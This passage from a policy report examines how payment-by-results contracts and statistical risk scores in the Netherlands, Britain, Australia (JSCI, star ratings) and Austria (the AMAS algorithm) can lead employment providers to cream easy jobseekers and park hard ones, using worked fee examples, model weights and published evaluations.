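Parking is harder to detect, because the data don't show how much a firm spent on each client. Koning and Heinrich reasoned that if firms moved their effort from hard cases to easy ones, the clients who did find jobs would find them sooner. Among disabled clients who found work, full payment by results shortened the time in the programme by 19 log points, or about 17%, which was more than the change in placement rates could explain. They found no such effect among the unemployed. Parking is a plausible explanation, but firms could also have worked faster with easy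 clients without doing less for the rest.

The study measures the effect of moving from half to full payment by results, so its baseline includes any creaming that half payment by results already caused. It also can't show how full payment by results would affect the hardest cases, because the agency never used it for unemployed people with bad job prospects or for people with mental impairments. Most of the disabled clients on these contracts were in a category that caseworkers had rated as having good prospects.

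### The British attempt to price difficulty

Contractors in the Work Programme, which ran in England, Scotland and Wales from 2011 to 2017, had to take the people assigned to them and, unlike Dutch firms, could not send them back. The main worry was therefore what happened to people after they joined. The Institute for Employment Studies' *The Work Programme* describes a small fee when someone joined and larger fees once that person had been in work for some months. Fees were higher for groups that the government considered harder to help.

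A contractor that must accept everyone faces a different calculation from a training centre that chooses its trainees. In the earlier example, a course raises the chance of work by 5 points for the easy case, 15 for the middle case and 10 for the hard case. If the contractor earns £4,000 per job and the course costs £500, training brings in expected extra revenue of £200 for the easy case, £600 for the middle case and £400 for the hard case, so the contractor profits only from training the middle case.

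The contractor will usually collect the fee for the easy case anyway, so it has no reason to spend money on it. It parks the hard case without creaming the easy one. In practice, a contractor that can't predict how much a client would gain from help may still choose whom to help by their baseline chance of finding work, which can bring creaming back.

A higher fee can solve the problem for a whole group, but not if some members would gain too little from training. At £6,000 per job, training the hard case brings in £600 and becomes worthwhile. Training someone in the same group who would gain only 5 percentage points brings in £300, so the contractor still does better by parking them.

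The Work Programme had nine payment groups, based largely on the benefit a person received. In *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, Carter and Whitworth (2015) found that people within each group varied enough to conclude that the groups seemed more likely to "design in" creaming and parking than to prevent them. This shows that contractors had an incentive to discriminate within groups, but it doesn't measure how often they did. In a post about the article on Cambridge University Press's site, *Government’s flagship Welfare-to-Work scheme*, they call the results for people on sickness benefit disappointing. They doubt that a separate scheme for this group would be the best remedy, and argue for support based on each person's needs, whatever benefit they receive.

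A later government evaluation was more favourable to the programme. It compared participants with similar people who had not taken part, according to the Cabinet Office's *The work programme*. Participants spent 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits, and the Department for Work and Pensions put the return at £3.21 for every £1 spent. The programme worked less well for some kinds of participant, which could be a sign of parking or could mean that the same help did less for them.

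The evaluation covered only the largest payment group, people aged 25 and over who had been on unemployment benefits for a year, FE News reported. It therefore left out people on sickness benefit, whose payment groups grew from 5% of participants at the start to 30% when referrals ended in 2017, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. That shift could have lowered the programme's overall placement rate even if contractors treated every client as before.

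## Australia: a risk score that sets services and fees

Britain's Work Programme paid providers more for jobseekers who were harder to place, judging difficulty mainly by the benefit a person received. Australia has tried to judge it person by person, using a statistical score called the Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI) that estimates each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. The government has used the score both to decide who gets more help and to set the fees that private providers earn for getting people into work. The score works against creaming, but providers' fees and performance ratings can encourage it.

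### From questionnaire to score

Australia used to give early help to whole groups, such as migrants and single parents. Group membership was too crude a guide, so in the 1993–94 budget the government began to move towards targeting help by individual risk. The employment department then built the JSCI for the 1998 launch of Job Network, a market of private, charitable and public providers that replaced the national employment service.

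Duell and de Moraes describe how the department derived the points. It sent a questionnaire to people who had been on the unemployment register 12 to 15 months earlier, in late 1995 and early 1996. This gap was long enough to distinguish those who had stayed unemployed from those who had found work. Analysts then estimated how much each trait, such as age or schooling, added to the risk of long-term unemployment when the other traits stayed the same, and converted those estimates into points.

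The analysts left out people on full-time programmes such as JobSkills, so the model came closer to predicting how job seekers would fare without help. They could not test homelessness or criminal records with the survey, so a working group added these factors on its own judgement. Other factors relied on group averages. The original version, for example, sorted countries of birth into three groups by migrants' unemployment rates in Australia, which ranged from about 5% to 54%, and gave more points to groups with higher rates.

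The table shows the main factors in the 2022 version, from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Job Seeker Snapshot Overview* (2022).

| Area | What the department records | Examples of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Work history | Status over the previous two years | Full-time work; irregular work; caring or studying |
| Education | Highest level, and whether qualifications are usable in Australia | Degree; Year 10 or 11; Year 9 or below |
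| Health | Disabilities, medical conditions and capacity for work | 23–29 hours a week; 15–22; under 15 |
| Background | Indigenous status, country of birth, refugee status, English | Good, mixed or poor English |
| Circumstances | Housing, family, caring, transport, criminal convictions | Own transport; public transport; none |
| Official records | Age, sex, region, time on benefits | Under 12 months on benefits; 60 months or more |

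Jobseekers can answer the questions online in about ten minutes, or go through them with a government agency or a provider. The points for the answers add up to a single score, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of staying unemployed for at least 12 months. From time to time the department re-estimates the points on recent data using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its overview does not give the points for each answer, so jobseekers cannot use it to work out their scores.

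In 2004, researchers reinterviewed a sample of jobseekers to check their scores. They found that Centrelink, the benefits agency that ran the original interviews, had identified the right funding level in 90.3% of cases, up from 82.6% in 2002. These figures measure how accurately staff recorded people's circumstances, not how many people with high scores became long-term unemployed. A 2005 assessment that Duell and de Moraes quote rated the model's predictive power "low to moderate". It added that this was usual for such models, and that the JSCI was quite effective at predicting how claimants as a whole left benefits.

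The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations acknowledged in its *Supplementary Submission to Productivity Commission Review of Job Network* (2002) that some jobseekers would not disclose sensitive facts to Centrelink, so the JSCI could understate their disadvantage. For example, a man who does not disclose a prison sentence gets a lower score. He may then get less help, and his provider may get a lower fee for finding him work.

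### From score to service

The JSCI ranks jobseekers by score, but its designers accepted that no obvious threshold separates one level of help from another. In Job Network's early years, officials moved the thresholds slightly so that providers would have enough clients to stay in business, a reason unrelated to jobseekers' needs. This changed the allocation rule but not the predictions. The *Government's Response to the Productivity Commission Independent Review of Job Networks* (2002) calls these changes "small adjustments" and accepts the advice of the Productivity Commission, an independent government advisory body, not to use the thresholds in this way.

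Under Job Network, people below the threshold got help searching for a job, while people above it qualified for Intensive Assistance, in which a provider worked with them individually. From 2003, people who had been unemployed for a long time could also qualify, whatever their score. Job Services Australia replaced Job Network in 2009, and jobactive, which had three streams, followed in 2015. The score placed people in Stream A or B and flagged those with severe or multiple barriers for a fuller Employment Services Assessment, which could put them in Stream C.

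Workforce Australia replaced jobactive in July 2022. It offers an online service for people who can manage their own job search and a provider for those who need more help. The score guides people towards one or the other. Some answers, such as those about disability or a personal crisis, can still lead to the fuller assessment. Someone who reports trouble using the internet gets a message suggesting a provider.

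Poor internet skills can also keep people from completing the questionnaire online. In a trial between July 2018 and March 2020, around half of the people selected never did so, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *The Online Job Seeker Classification Instrument (JSCI) Trial evaluation*. Digital literacy accounted for most of the differences in completion rates between groups. But after analysts allowed for this, people with a disability or unstable housing, whom a risk score is supposed to find, were still less likely to complete it. People who didn't complete it online could answer by telephone or in person. The department also lets people in the online service move to a provider at any time.

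### How providers earn fees and stars

Under Job Network, providers collected one outcome fee when a client had been in a job for 13 weeks and another after 26 weeks. Fees were higher for clients with higher scores. By the time of jobactive, more than half of providers' funding depended on outcomes (O'Sullivan, McGann and Considine, 2019, *The Category Game and its impact on Street-Level Bureaucrats and Jobseekers*). The outcome payment for a client out of work for less than two years ranged from A$1,550 in Stream A to A$5,500 in Stream C.

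Providers also competed for ratings of one to five stars, which the government first published in full in March 2001. *Measuring performance in Australia's Job Network (C)* (O'Flynn, 2007) explains how the department calculated them. For each indicator, such as the share of clients in a job that lasted 13 weeks, the department used a regression to estimate how many successes to expect given a site's mix of clients and local labour market. It compared this estimate with the actual number, then combined the indicators into one score that gave more weight to lasting jobs. The stars showed how each site performed relative to the others, so a site's rating could fall even if its performance improved.

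A small provider could get a high rating. In the Perth region in January 2001, one provider had five stars for job matching with 90 placements, while another had one and a half stars with 2,887.

For contracts starting in 2003, providers rated at least three and a half stars, about 60% of the total, could continue without bidding. The rest had to compete in an open tender.

Like the American formula, this adjustment gave providers less reason to cream. They also had to accept everyone referred to them, as British contractors did, so parking was the greater risk.

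The adjustment left out some known barriers to work. The factors O'Flynn lists include age, education, disability and length of unemployment, but not criminal convictions or unstable housing, both of which count in the JSCI. A provider with many homeless clients could therefore look worse than it was.

Some providers complained early on that the ratings did not properly account for local conditions. Access Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the method for the department in 2002, found it sound and attributed most of the complaints to misunderstanding. However, it recommended a further regional adjustment, which the department made.

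Doubts about the star ratings continued under jobactive. O'Hara pointed out in *Is the star system keeping you up at night?* that when the first jobactive ratings came out in August 2016, jobseekers in Cranbourne could choose among three five-star providers, while the three providers in Melton had one star each. Melton's providers may all have been poor, or the formula may have missed something about Melton.

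### Two people in the same fee band

Suppose two people in Stream C, both out of work for less than two years, join the same provider. Without extra help, one has a 15% chance of getting a job and keeping it for 26 weeks, and the other has a 35% chance. If we treat the fee as a single payment, the provider earns A$5,500 for either success. Without giving either person extra help, it would earn an average of A$825 (0.15 × A$5,500) from the first and A$1,925 from the second.

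Now suppose the provider can buy coaching at A$500 a person, and that coaching raises anyone's chance by two-fifths.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without coaching | 15% | 35% |
| Chance with coaching | 21% | 49% |
| Expected extra fee income | A$330 | A$770 |
| Expected profit after paying for coaching | −A$170 | A$270 |

The provider makes money by coaching the second person and loses money by coaching the first. Probably neither would find work without help, so this is creaming only in the sense of favouring the easier case within the band.

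This result holds only if coaching helps the second person more. If coaching raised both people's chances by ten percentage points, it would bring in A$550 for each, and the provider would have no reason to prefer one. But if Australian advisers, like the American caseworkers, forecast outcomes better than gains, they will tend to decide whom to coach based on clients' prospects anyway.

The ratings could add to the pressure if their formula did not distinguish between the two people. A provider that could replace the first with another client like the second would then raise its expected fees by A$1,100 and improve its rating without coaching anyone.

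The government would have to pay about A$12,800 for the first person's success to make coaching that person as profitable as coaching the second, and it would need a score that could tell the two apart. In 2002 the Productivity Commission recommended more payment categories, but only if the JSCI could classify people reliably enough. In its response, the Australian Government rejected the recommendation, saying that more categories would complicate the payment system and that disadvantage came more from combinations of barriers than from membership of a group. It agreed with the Commission that the JSCI might not be able to distinguish small differences in risk.

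Professor Jeff Borland described the same trade-off two decades later, in evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *Supporting jobseekers and employers*. He said that too many categories make funding complex and increase misclassification, while too few encourage providers to cream and park.

### Changing a client's category

Providers also have a reason to move clients into higher fee bands. A Stream A client with a 35% chance of success is worth about A$540 to a provider on average. In Stream C, a client with the same chance would be worth A$1,925.

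O'Sullivan and colleagues studied how staff dealt with these categories at four jobactive offices over 18 months. They observed appointments and staff meetings, and interviewed advisers every eight to ten weeks about particular clients, 106 in all. The offices got nine of these clients moved to a higher stream, seven moved into another programme, and another eight reassessed as able to work fewer hours. The researchers found no attempt to move anyone to a lower stream.

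A reduction in hours could help a provider because a part-time job would then count as a full success. "It's easier to get a 15-hour job", one adviser said. Advisers had targets of 8 to 15 placements a month, which managers tracked on whiteboards.

Staff knew that Stream C paid more, and the moves look like gaming, but some people really were in the wrong stream, including a homeless man whom Centrelink had put in Stream A. Staff could not change a stream themselves. The client had to ask Centrelink for a new assessment, usually with medical evidence, and Centrelink had to agree. The fact that all the moves were upwards does not prove gaming, because people who hide their problems at the first interview get scores that are too low, and correcting those errors means moving people up.

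Moving someone to a higher stream is not creaming, because it can bring that person more help. Removing clients from a provider's caseload is closer to parking. Staff tried to transfer 21 clients to Disability Employment Services, a separate programme, and succeeded with seven. One adviser said that when a client she couldn't work with left, "you open another spot up". O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that these transfers could be a more efficient form of parking, although another adviser thought clients would get more suitable help in the other programme.

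Staff also encouraged 15 people to apply for temporary exemptions, usually on medical grounds. An exemption protected clients from penalties for missing compulsory activities. It could also protect the provider's rating, because a fifth of the rating depended on how many clients started, and how quickly, in Work for the Dole, an unpaid community work scheme. But a provider had no duty to help exempt clients and earned nothing for placing them, so these clients could end up with no support.

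The four offices came from a list of 29 high-performing offices whose managers had agreed in principle to take part. The study is good evidence of how staff used the categories, but the sample is too small and selective to show how common these practices were nationally.

Providers had a more direct incentive to raise scores in Disability Employment Services, because they could complete the JSCI themselves and the answers helped set their funding. Under the Department of Social Services' *Job Seeker Classification Instrument Guidelines* (2023), they were to document every change and ask the client to sign the result. A rule added in March 2020 barred providers from lowering a client's recorded level of education, since a lower level would tend to raise the score.

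### Evidence that providers neglect hard cases

People understood from the start of Job Network that private providers might give too little help to hard-to-place jobseekers. The Productivity Commission's *Independent review of the Job Network* (2002) was fairly favourable. It found that Job Network had made little difference to net employment, but that earlier programmes had done no better and had cost more. It recommended keeping the market and improving it, partly by better targeting help for disadvantaged people.

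The clearest early sign of parking came from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' own evaluation. The department told the Commission that activity in Intensive Assistance fell the longer a person received help, apart from some rise near the end. Providers may have given up on people who proved hard to place, but they may also have done the most useful things first and had less to offer later.

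The government decided to make the help shorter and more intensive, and to pay higher fees for people who had been unemployed longer. Against the Commission's advice, it also kept a minimum schedule of contact between providers and clients, because it believed some people would otherwise get too little service. It was wary of the Commission's proposal to replace tendering with licences, partly because licensed providers might concentrate on the easiest clients and do as little as possible for the rest.

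Outsiders had little data to check whether these measures worked. *The Job Network and Underemployment* (Stromback, 2008) notes that the system held up-to-date information on every jobseeker, but the public could see very little of it. It reports that in the year to June 2006, providers placed 181,800 clients of the intensive services in jobs that lasted at least 13 weeks, and that 93,200 of these clients, about half, counted as disadvantaged. Without the share of all clients who were disadvantaged, these figures can't show whether providers were creaming.

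Stromback also found that the department's surveys implied about 261,000 people were in work three months after leaving intensive services, some 80,000 more than the official number of placements. The gap may be because many people had found jobs themselves. If so, the employment rate after the programme overstated what providers had achieved.

Under jobactive, results for the hardest cases were poor. Even at the four high-performing offices, only 6.7% to 10.6% of Stream C clients stayed in work for 26 weeks in the contract's first year. Nationally, Stream C clients had spent an average of about five years in employment services. Parking could explain these results, but so could ineffective help or illness that makes a job unrealistic.

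Surveys of front-line staff show more directly what providers do. *The Policymaker's Dilemma* (Considine, O'Sullivan and Nguyen) uses online surveys from 2008 and 2012 to compare Britain, which was giving contractors more freedom, with Australia, which had been regulating them more closely. British staff reported more practices associated with creaming and parking in 2012 than in 2008, which fits the view that freedom makes parking easier. But staff were describing their own work, and things other than the contracts may have changed between the surveys.

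Closer regulation also has drawbacks. The Parliament of Australia's *Critique and analysis of the current Australian system*, from a 2023 inquiry, summarises 2011 research that compared Australian services in 1998 and 2008. By 2008, services had become more standardised, and staff felt less able to trust their own judgement. A rule that guarantees every client an appointment can stop a provider from ignoring someone altogether, but it can't ensure the appointment is useful.

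For *Australian unemployed workers' experiences of being parked and creamed by employment providers*, O'Halloran, Farnworth and Thomacos (2020) held focus groups with people who said that providers had parked or creamed them. Participants cared more about what happened in appointments than how often they had them. Those who had been creamed didn't see it as a benefit, because quick placements often led to insecure work or too few hours.

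Some participants described another kind of creaming, in which providers tried to take credit for jobs that people had found themselves, sometimes by pressuring them. Higher fees for harder cases would not prevent this. The researchers conclude that creaming and parking are pervasive, but focus groups of people who report these experiences can't show how common they are.

The 2023 parliamentary inquiry was much more critical than the Productivity Commission had been, and concluded that full marketisation had failed. Its chair, the government MP Julian Hill, wrote that Australia no longer had "an effective, coherent national employment services system", Inside Story reported. The committee said that payment by outcomes had led Job Network providers to cream and park, and that closer monitoring had raised costs with limited success. It called creaming and parking "almost unavoidable" in such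 a market.

That goes further than the evidence it cites, which is mostly earlier research and testimony. The Dutch study had a comparison group, so it is better evidence of what payment by results causes.

Providers told the committee that they tried to build clients' skills, but that under the funding rules they could stay in business only by moving people into any job as quickly as possible. Michael McGann, one of the researchers who studied the four offices, also blamed the incentives, including providers' fear of losing their contracts. The OECD told the committee that a government will be paying too much or too little for outcomes at any point in the economic cycle.

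Workforce Australia reduced the scope for creaming by moving a large share of jobseekers to a government-run online service. Providers cannot collect fees for jobs these people find while using it. But the clients who remain with providers still differ in their job prospects. Some witnesses also questioned whether the government had spent the savings on better help for these clients.

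## Austria: what the published documents show

In Austria, the risk of creaming lay in the allocation rule. The AMS planned to have its own advisers use AMAS and to steer expensive support programmes away from the people with the worst job prospects. In Australia, by contrast, a high risk score brings more help, and creaming can arise from how private providers respond to fees and ratings.

Because AMAS never went into nationwide use, outsiders have mostly had to study it through documents. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written for Synthesis Forschung, the Viennese research firm that built the model, describes the method. AMS's *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019) is a letter in which the agency's chairman, Herbert Buchinger, answered 20 questions from the Ombud for Equal Treatment, a state anti-discrimination body.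 Allhutter, Cech and colleagues analysed both documents and six others in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). They did not interview caseworkers because it was still unclear how staff would use the scores.

### Two forecasts for each person

AMAS forecast each unemployed person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months (the short-term target) and at least 180 days in the next 24 months (the long-term target). The days could add up over separate periods, and a hotel worker who found one six-month season in two years would meet the long-term target. Neither target took pay into account. The AMS chose these periods, and the Ombudsman Board, which investigates complaints about public authorities, criticised the lack of an explanation for them.

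People with a short-term chance above 66% went into group A, and people with a long-term chance below 25% went into group C. Everyone else went into group B. A few fixed rules overrode the scores (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, Austrian Institute of Economic Research, 2022). Anyone with a promise of a job went into A. Everyone under 18 went into B, and so did 18- to 24-year-olds whose scores would have put them in C, because Austria guarantees training to young people.

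The forecasts used 13 characteristics, all from records the AMS already held. One was the length of the current unemployment spell. The table lists the other twelve, with the weights that Holl and colleagues published for the short-term forecast at the start of a spell.

| Characteristic | Published weights |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Sex | Woman −0.14 |
| Age | 30–49 −0.13; 50 or over −0.70 |
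| Citizenship | Other EU country +0.16; non-EU country −0.05 |
| Education | Apprenticeship or vocational school +0.28; upper secondary or higher +0.01 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Occupation | Production +0.17 |
| Local labour market, in five types | Type 2 −0.34; type 3 −0.18; type 4 −0.83; type 5 −0.82 |
| Share of past four years in work | Under 75% −0.74 |
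| Number of past four years with a spell on the AMS register | One +0.65; two +1.19; three or four +1.98 |
| Any past spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Most intensive programme in past four years | Supportive −0.57; training −0.21; subsidised work −0.43 |

The type of local labour market is the only variable in the model that describes something other than the job seeker. The law also allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but Allhutter and colleagues found that the AMS used none of it in the model.

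### Working out one score

If none of the weights apply to someone, his total is the starting value of 0.10. This is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who has a service occupation and lives in an area with a favourable labour market. He has worked for at least three-quarters of the past four years and has not been on the register in that time. The model uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−total), to convert his total into a chance of 52%.

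A hypothetical 34-year-old Austrian shop assistant has finished an apprenticeship, looks after a child and lives in a type 3 area. She has worked steadily and has had one short spell on the register. Her total is 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.28 − 0.15 − 0.18 + 0.65 = 0.43, which gives her a 61% chance of 90 days' work within seven months, too low for group A. Holl and colleagues did not publish the long-term equation, so nobody can calculate whether she would fall into group C, but with a short-term chance this high she would almost certainly be in group B.

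A father with the same record gets neither the deduction for women nor the one for care duties. His total is 0.72 and his chance is 67%, which puts him in group A. In this case, the two deductions that caused the most public anger would have moved the woman into the group that was to get more help. At age 52, her chance would drop to 47%, and a health impairment would then reduce it to 31%.

Some of the weights look odd if read as causes. People who had been on the register in three or four of the past four years were much more likely to find work than people who had never been on it, perhaps because many were seasonal workers between jobs. People who had taken part in a programme were less likely to find work, but advisers may have sent people with poorer prospects on programmes, so these weights are not evidence that the programmes did harm.

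The published equation only illustrates how AMAS worked. Eppel and colleagues explain that the system looked up past job seekers with exactly the same combination of characteristics and used the share of them who had met the target as the forecast, rather than calculating each person's chance from a regression. If 25 of 50 such people had found enough work, the forecast was 50%.

This method lets the effect of a characteristic differ between combinations, so there was no single deduction for being a woman. It also makes forecasts based on few cases fragile. The characteristics allow 81,000 combinations, of which about 29,000 occurred in practice, and Synthesis accepted any with at least ten past cases. In a group of ten, seven successes put a new client in A and six put her in B. If a combination had fewer than ten cases, Synthesis dropped characteristics one at a time until the group was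 large enough.

The "96 models" in the Austrian debate are versions of this calculation. Synthesis made a separate forecast for each combination of the two targets, twelve points in a spell of unemployment (from the first day to 48 months) and four populations. One population had complete records for the past four years. The others were young people starting work, people with a migration background, and everyone else with gaps in their records.

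Whether someone is in C depends a great deal on which of the twelve points in time is considered. Among people with complete records, only 4% were in C when they registered and 32% were in A. Of those still on the register, 45% were in C after 12 months and 65% after 24 months. Group C was therefore largely made up of people who moved into it as their unemployment went on. Gaps in a person's record could also put them in C from the first day. Among people with fragmented records in Vienna, 29% started in C and practically none in A.

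### What each group was to get

Eppel and colleagues and the AMS's letter describe the planned allocation rule.

| Group | Counselling | Expensive programmes |
|---|---|---|
| A (high chance) | Little, at the AMS's service desks | Mostly closed |
| B (middle) | Intensive, from AMS advisers | Open |
| C (low chance) | From AMS advisers or an outside organisation, as the client preferred | No longer offered as a rule |

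The AMS planned to offer four kinds of programme mainly to people in B: training courses, grants for course fees, wage subsidies for employers, and temporary jobs in social enterprises and non-profit projects. In 2020 the AMS spent about €1,100 on each person who received a course grant and €4,450 on each wage subsidy. A place in a social enterprise cost €7,829 and one in a non-profit project €9,200. For people in C, the AMS hoped outside counselling would lead to about as much employment as these programmes at a much lower cost.

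Whether C would have received less help depends on which kinds of help are counted. The AMS told the Ombud that the outside organisations offered at least twice as much contact as its own advisers, and that its principle was to give more intensive support to people with lower chances. Eppel and colleagues, drawing on planning documents from 2020, report that B was to have far more contact than either of the other groups. Both accounts could be true if the second covers only contact with the AMS. People in C might have seen a counsellor often and still have had little chance of a course or a subsidised job. That would be parking only in a limited sense, but anyone whom a wage subsidy would have got into work would still have lost out.

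The written rule also became stricter. In April 2019 the AMS's board wanted to pay higher wage subsidies for people with lower long-term employment chances, and to offer the most expensive programmes wherever an adviser or outside counsellor expected them to succeed. The plans that Eppel and colleagues describe reserved wage subsidies, among other programmes, largely for group B.

Existing commitments to priority groups, including older people, disabled people and the long-term unemployed, took precedence over the three-group classification. An adviser could also move a client to another group. In a pilot, advisers agreed with the computer's classification in three out of four cases, and where they disagreed they tended to be slightly more pessimistic. The AMS therefore planned an extra check, with tests and interviews, before an adviser's decision to move someone down into C could take effect.

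### The assumption behind the rule

The plan to concentrate expensive programmes on people in the middle of the scale made sense only if those programmes did little for people at either end. The 96 models predicted employment but did not measure how much the programmes helped.

The AMS reasoned that people in group A would soon find work anyway, and that a long course could keep them out of a job they would otherwise have taken. Buchinger wrote that people on the margins of the labour market often benefited more from intensive counselling than from training or employment projects. In a short text explaining AMAS to clients, the AMS also argued that its own advisers would have more time for the middle group and for finding vacancies if outside organisations took over the individual counselling of people with low chances.

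The argument about group A is plausible on arithmetic alone, since people with a high chance of finding work have little room to gain. People in group C have much more room, so the case for withholding expensive programmes from them needed evidence of how well those programmes worked for people like them.

The AMS needed to know whether the new outside counselling helped as much as the programmes it was to replace, but most of the evidence it gave the Ombud was about other things. It reported that at least 80% of its forecasts for A and 85% of those for C turned out right, which shows that the model could sort people by their prospects. It described the comparison with advisers' own judgements and said that combining its system with their corrections would certainly give the best results, but it gave no figures for that combination. The most relevant evidence was an evaluation of the counselling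 pilot, whose results the AMS called encouraging. Even good results would show only that the counselling helped, not how it compared with the existing programmes.

In 2022, Eppel and colleagues tested whether AMAS was a suitable tool for directing programmes, which they say nobody had done before. They found that the low group (C) did not generally gain less from programmes. They suspect that the AMS had been looking at placement rates, which would be higher in group B than in group C even if the programmes did nothing. If so, the AMS could have been misled just by using placement rates as evidence of what works, without rewarding anyone for placements.

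### Where the objective came from

The plan dates from 2015. Unemployment had risen after the financial crisis, from 5.9% in 2008 to 9.1% in 2015, according to *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg 2020), a presentation on the reasons for AMAS. Long-term unemployment had stayed high even when the economy picked up, and the AMS believed that its programmes were achieving less for their cost. Its board told the supervisory council that the agency was strategically overstretched and recommended sorting clients by a statistical score.

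According to Allhutter and colleagues, the 2017 report *Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS)* by Austria's Court of Auditors (Rechnungshof) presented the algorithm as a project to increase efficiency at a time of rising client numbers, a flat budget and limited staff. In a speech in the parliamentary record, Nationalrat (2019), an MP quoted the audit as finding that support programmes had become less effective since 2010. The MP also said that the auditors had criticised the AMS for having no plan for people with low chances.

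A fall in effectiveness can mean that fewer participants had jobs afterwards, or that the programmes added less to their chances of having one. If the auditors measured how many had jobs, effectiveness would probably have fallen as unemployment rose, even if the programmes added as much as before. Only a fall in what the programmes added would be a reason to spend the money on different people.

According to Allhutter and colleagues, the aim had first been to serve more job seekers on the same budget, but by February 2019 the labour ministry expected AMAS to save staff and money. They link this to a broader emphasis on speed, citing a 2017 study by Penz and colleagues of employment agencies in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. It found that the agencies' main objective, and their most important performance indicator, was to get people back into work quickly and lastingly.

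An agency that wanted only to raise its placement rate would have put people in group A on its courses, but the AMS planned to do the opposite. It wanted to avoid paying for jobs that people would have found anyway, and to spend the savings where each euro would achieve most. That is close to maximising the number of additional jobs for a given budget. The misspecification was using a middling chance of employment as a stand-in for a large gain.

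The AMS also thought that the law left it little choice. Buchinger described a disagreement with Günther Kräuter of the Ombudsman Board over people in group C for whom a place in a social enterprise would probably not lead to a lasting job. Kräuter wanted them to be free to choose whether to take the place. Buchinger replied that the AMS had authority to pay for a programme only if it decided that the programme served the person's return to work, and that the offer was then binding, so a client who refused risked a penalty. On this reading, hardship alone could not justify a place. Buchinger also argued that AMAS could reconcile the duties in the employment service law to promote equal opportunities and to spend effectively.

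### Women, carers and older people

The deductions for women and for women with care duties caused a heated public debate. The AMS replied that the deductions reflected what had happened in the labour market, and that its regressions had found an effect of care duties on women's employment but none on men's. It added that the model raised the forecast for women who had been unemployed for a long time. Johannes Kopf, a member of its board, said the system "takes this reality into account, but logically it cannot discriminate itself". The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *An algorithm for the unemployed*, which summarises a study for the Chamber of Labour, quotes this remark as an example of the myth that technology is neutral.

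Kopf's defence fails logically, since an accurate forecast can still lead to discrimination if a rule uses it to give people less. But whether women would have got less depends on the rule, and here the figures partly support the AMS. Among new clients with complete records, 74% of women and 58% of men were in B, the group with full access to programmes. Another 21% of women and 39% of men were in A, and 5% of women and 3% of men were in C. The AMS told the Ombud that women were under-represented in C across all its unemployed clients.

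These figures are averages, and a woman just below the lower cut-off could still have lost access to a course because of her sex. Allhutter and colleagues also object that the model treated women as one group, although some industries prefer to hire them. The AMS pointed to its separate programmes for women, which it intended to keep. It said it would still spend a disproportionate share of its budget on them, but no longer necessarily half, because the minister had changed her instructions.

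The rule was potentially much harsher on older people and people in poor health. In the published equation, being 50 or over lowers the score five times as much as being a woman, and a health impairment lowers it nearly as much as age does. The AMS acknowledged that older people and refugees were over-represented in group C, but said it would offer them outside counselling more often and keep its programmes for people over 50 in full, with part of the budget reserved for that age group. Refugees had no such protection, because the minister's targets did not treat them as a priority group.

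In his closing summary, Buchinger conceded that lower chances of finding work could exclude people from some programmes, though not from counselling, and that this could lead to indirect unequal treatment. He thought the special programmes and reserved budgets kept the risk small enough to be lawful.

### How the AMS chose the cut-offs

The documents give two accounts of how the 66% and 25% cut-offs were chosen. Holl and colleagues discuss a standard statistical method, which picks the cut-off with the highest sum of two rates, the share of people who will find work who are correctly classified and the same share for people who won't. Buchinger told the Ombud that the AMS had set the cut-offs to reach the accuracy it wanted. In tests, forecasts were right more than 75% of the time in the top and bottom thirds of the scale and became less reliable towards the middle. The AMS therefore placed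 the cut-offs well apart, so that doubtful cases would go into B.

Allhutter and colleagues regard the two accounts as contradictory. The conflict may be smaller than they suggest, because Holl and colleagues write only that a cut-off *can* be chosen by the standard method. They do not derive the 66% or the 25% from it, and they mention elsewhere that the grouping took forecast accuracy into account.

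Neither account considers the effects of the programmes, which matter more to job seekers. A cut-off that decides who can get a €4,450 wage subsidy should depend on how much the subsidy helps people at each level of chance, but the AMS put its cut-offs where the forecasts became reliable. If it had required 95% accuracy for group C, the group would have been smaller and some people would have regained access to programmes, even though the programmes and their effects had not changed.

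A related criticism is that the AMS reported accuracy only for groups A and C, as precision, the share of people placed in a group whose outcome matched the model's forecast. Buchinger argued that B was the remainder, that the model made no forecast for people in it and so could not be wrong about them, and that the usual distinction between types of error made no sense there.

He was right about the definitions, but the precision figures leave out the mistakes that would have cost the AMS money. Of 1,000 new clients with complete records, about 320 are in A, and if 80% of those forecasts are right, some 256 of them find enough work within seven months. Another 640 are in B. Some of these will also find work quickly without help, and the AMS would have offered them its most expensive programmes. Precision for A would be 80% whether there were 100 such people or 300. As Allhutter and colleagues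 point out, an agency can keep precision constant while changing the size of a group and the number of people it wrongly leaves out. Calculating full error rates requires individual records, which the published documents do not contain.

### What an accurate bad forecast means

The Ombudsman Board raised a more basic objection in its report on 2018. It argued that if forecasts of poor chances had mostly come true, the AMS had not responded adequately to these people's difficulties and its support had not improved their chances. The accuracy of the forecasts for C, which the AMS presented as a strength of the model, could therefore be a sign that its help had failed.

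The 85% figure alone doesn't show whether the AMS's support helped people in group C. Suppose they would have an 8% chance without support and a 15% chance with it. The forecast of failure would be right for 85 people in every 100, as the AMS reported, even though support had nearly doubled their chances. The forecast would be equally accurate if everyone had a 15% chance to begin with and the support did nothing, or if they had received none. The Board was right that accurate forecasts may reflect failed support, but the figure doesn't justify its conclusion that support had brought no improvement.

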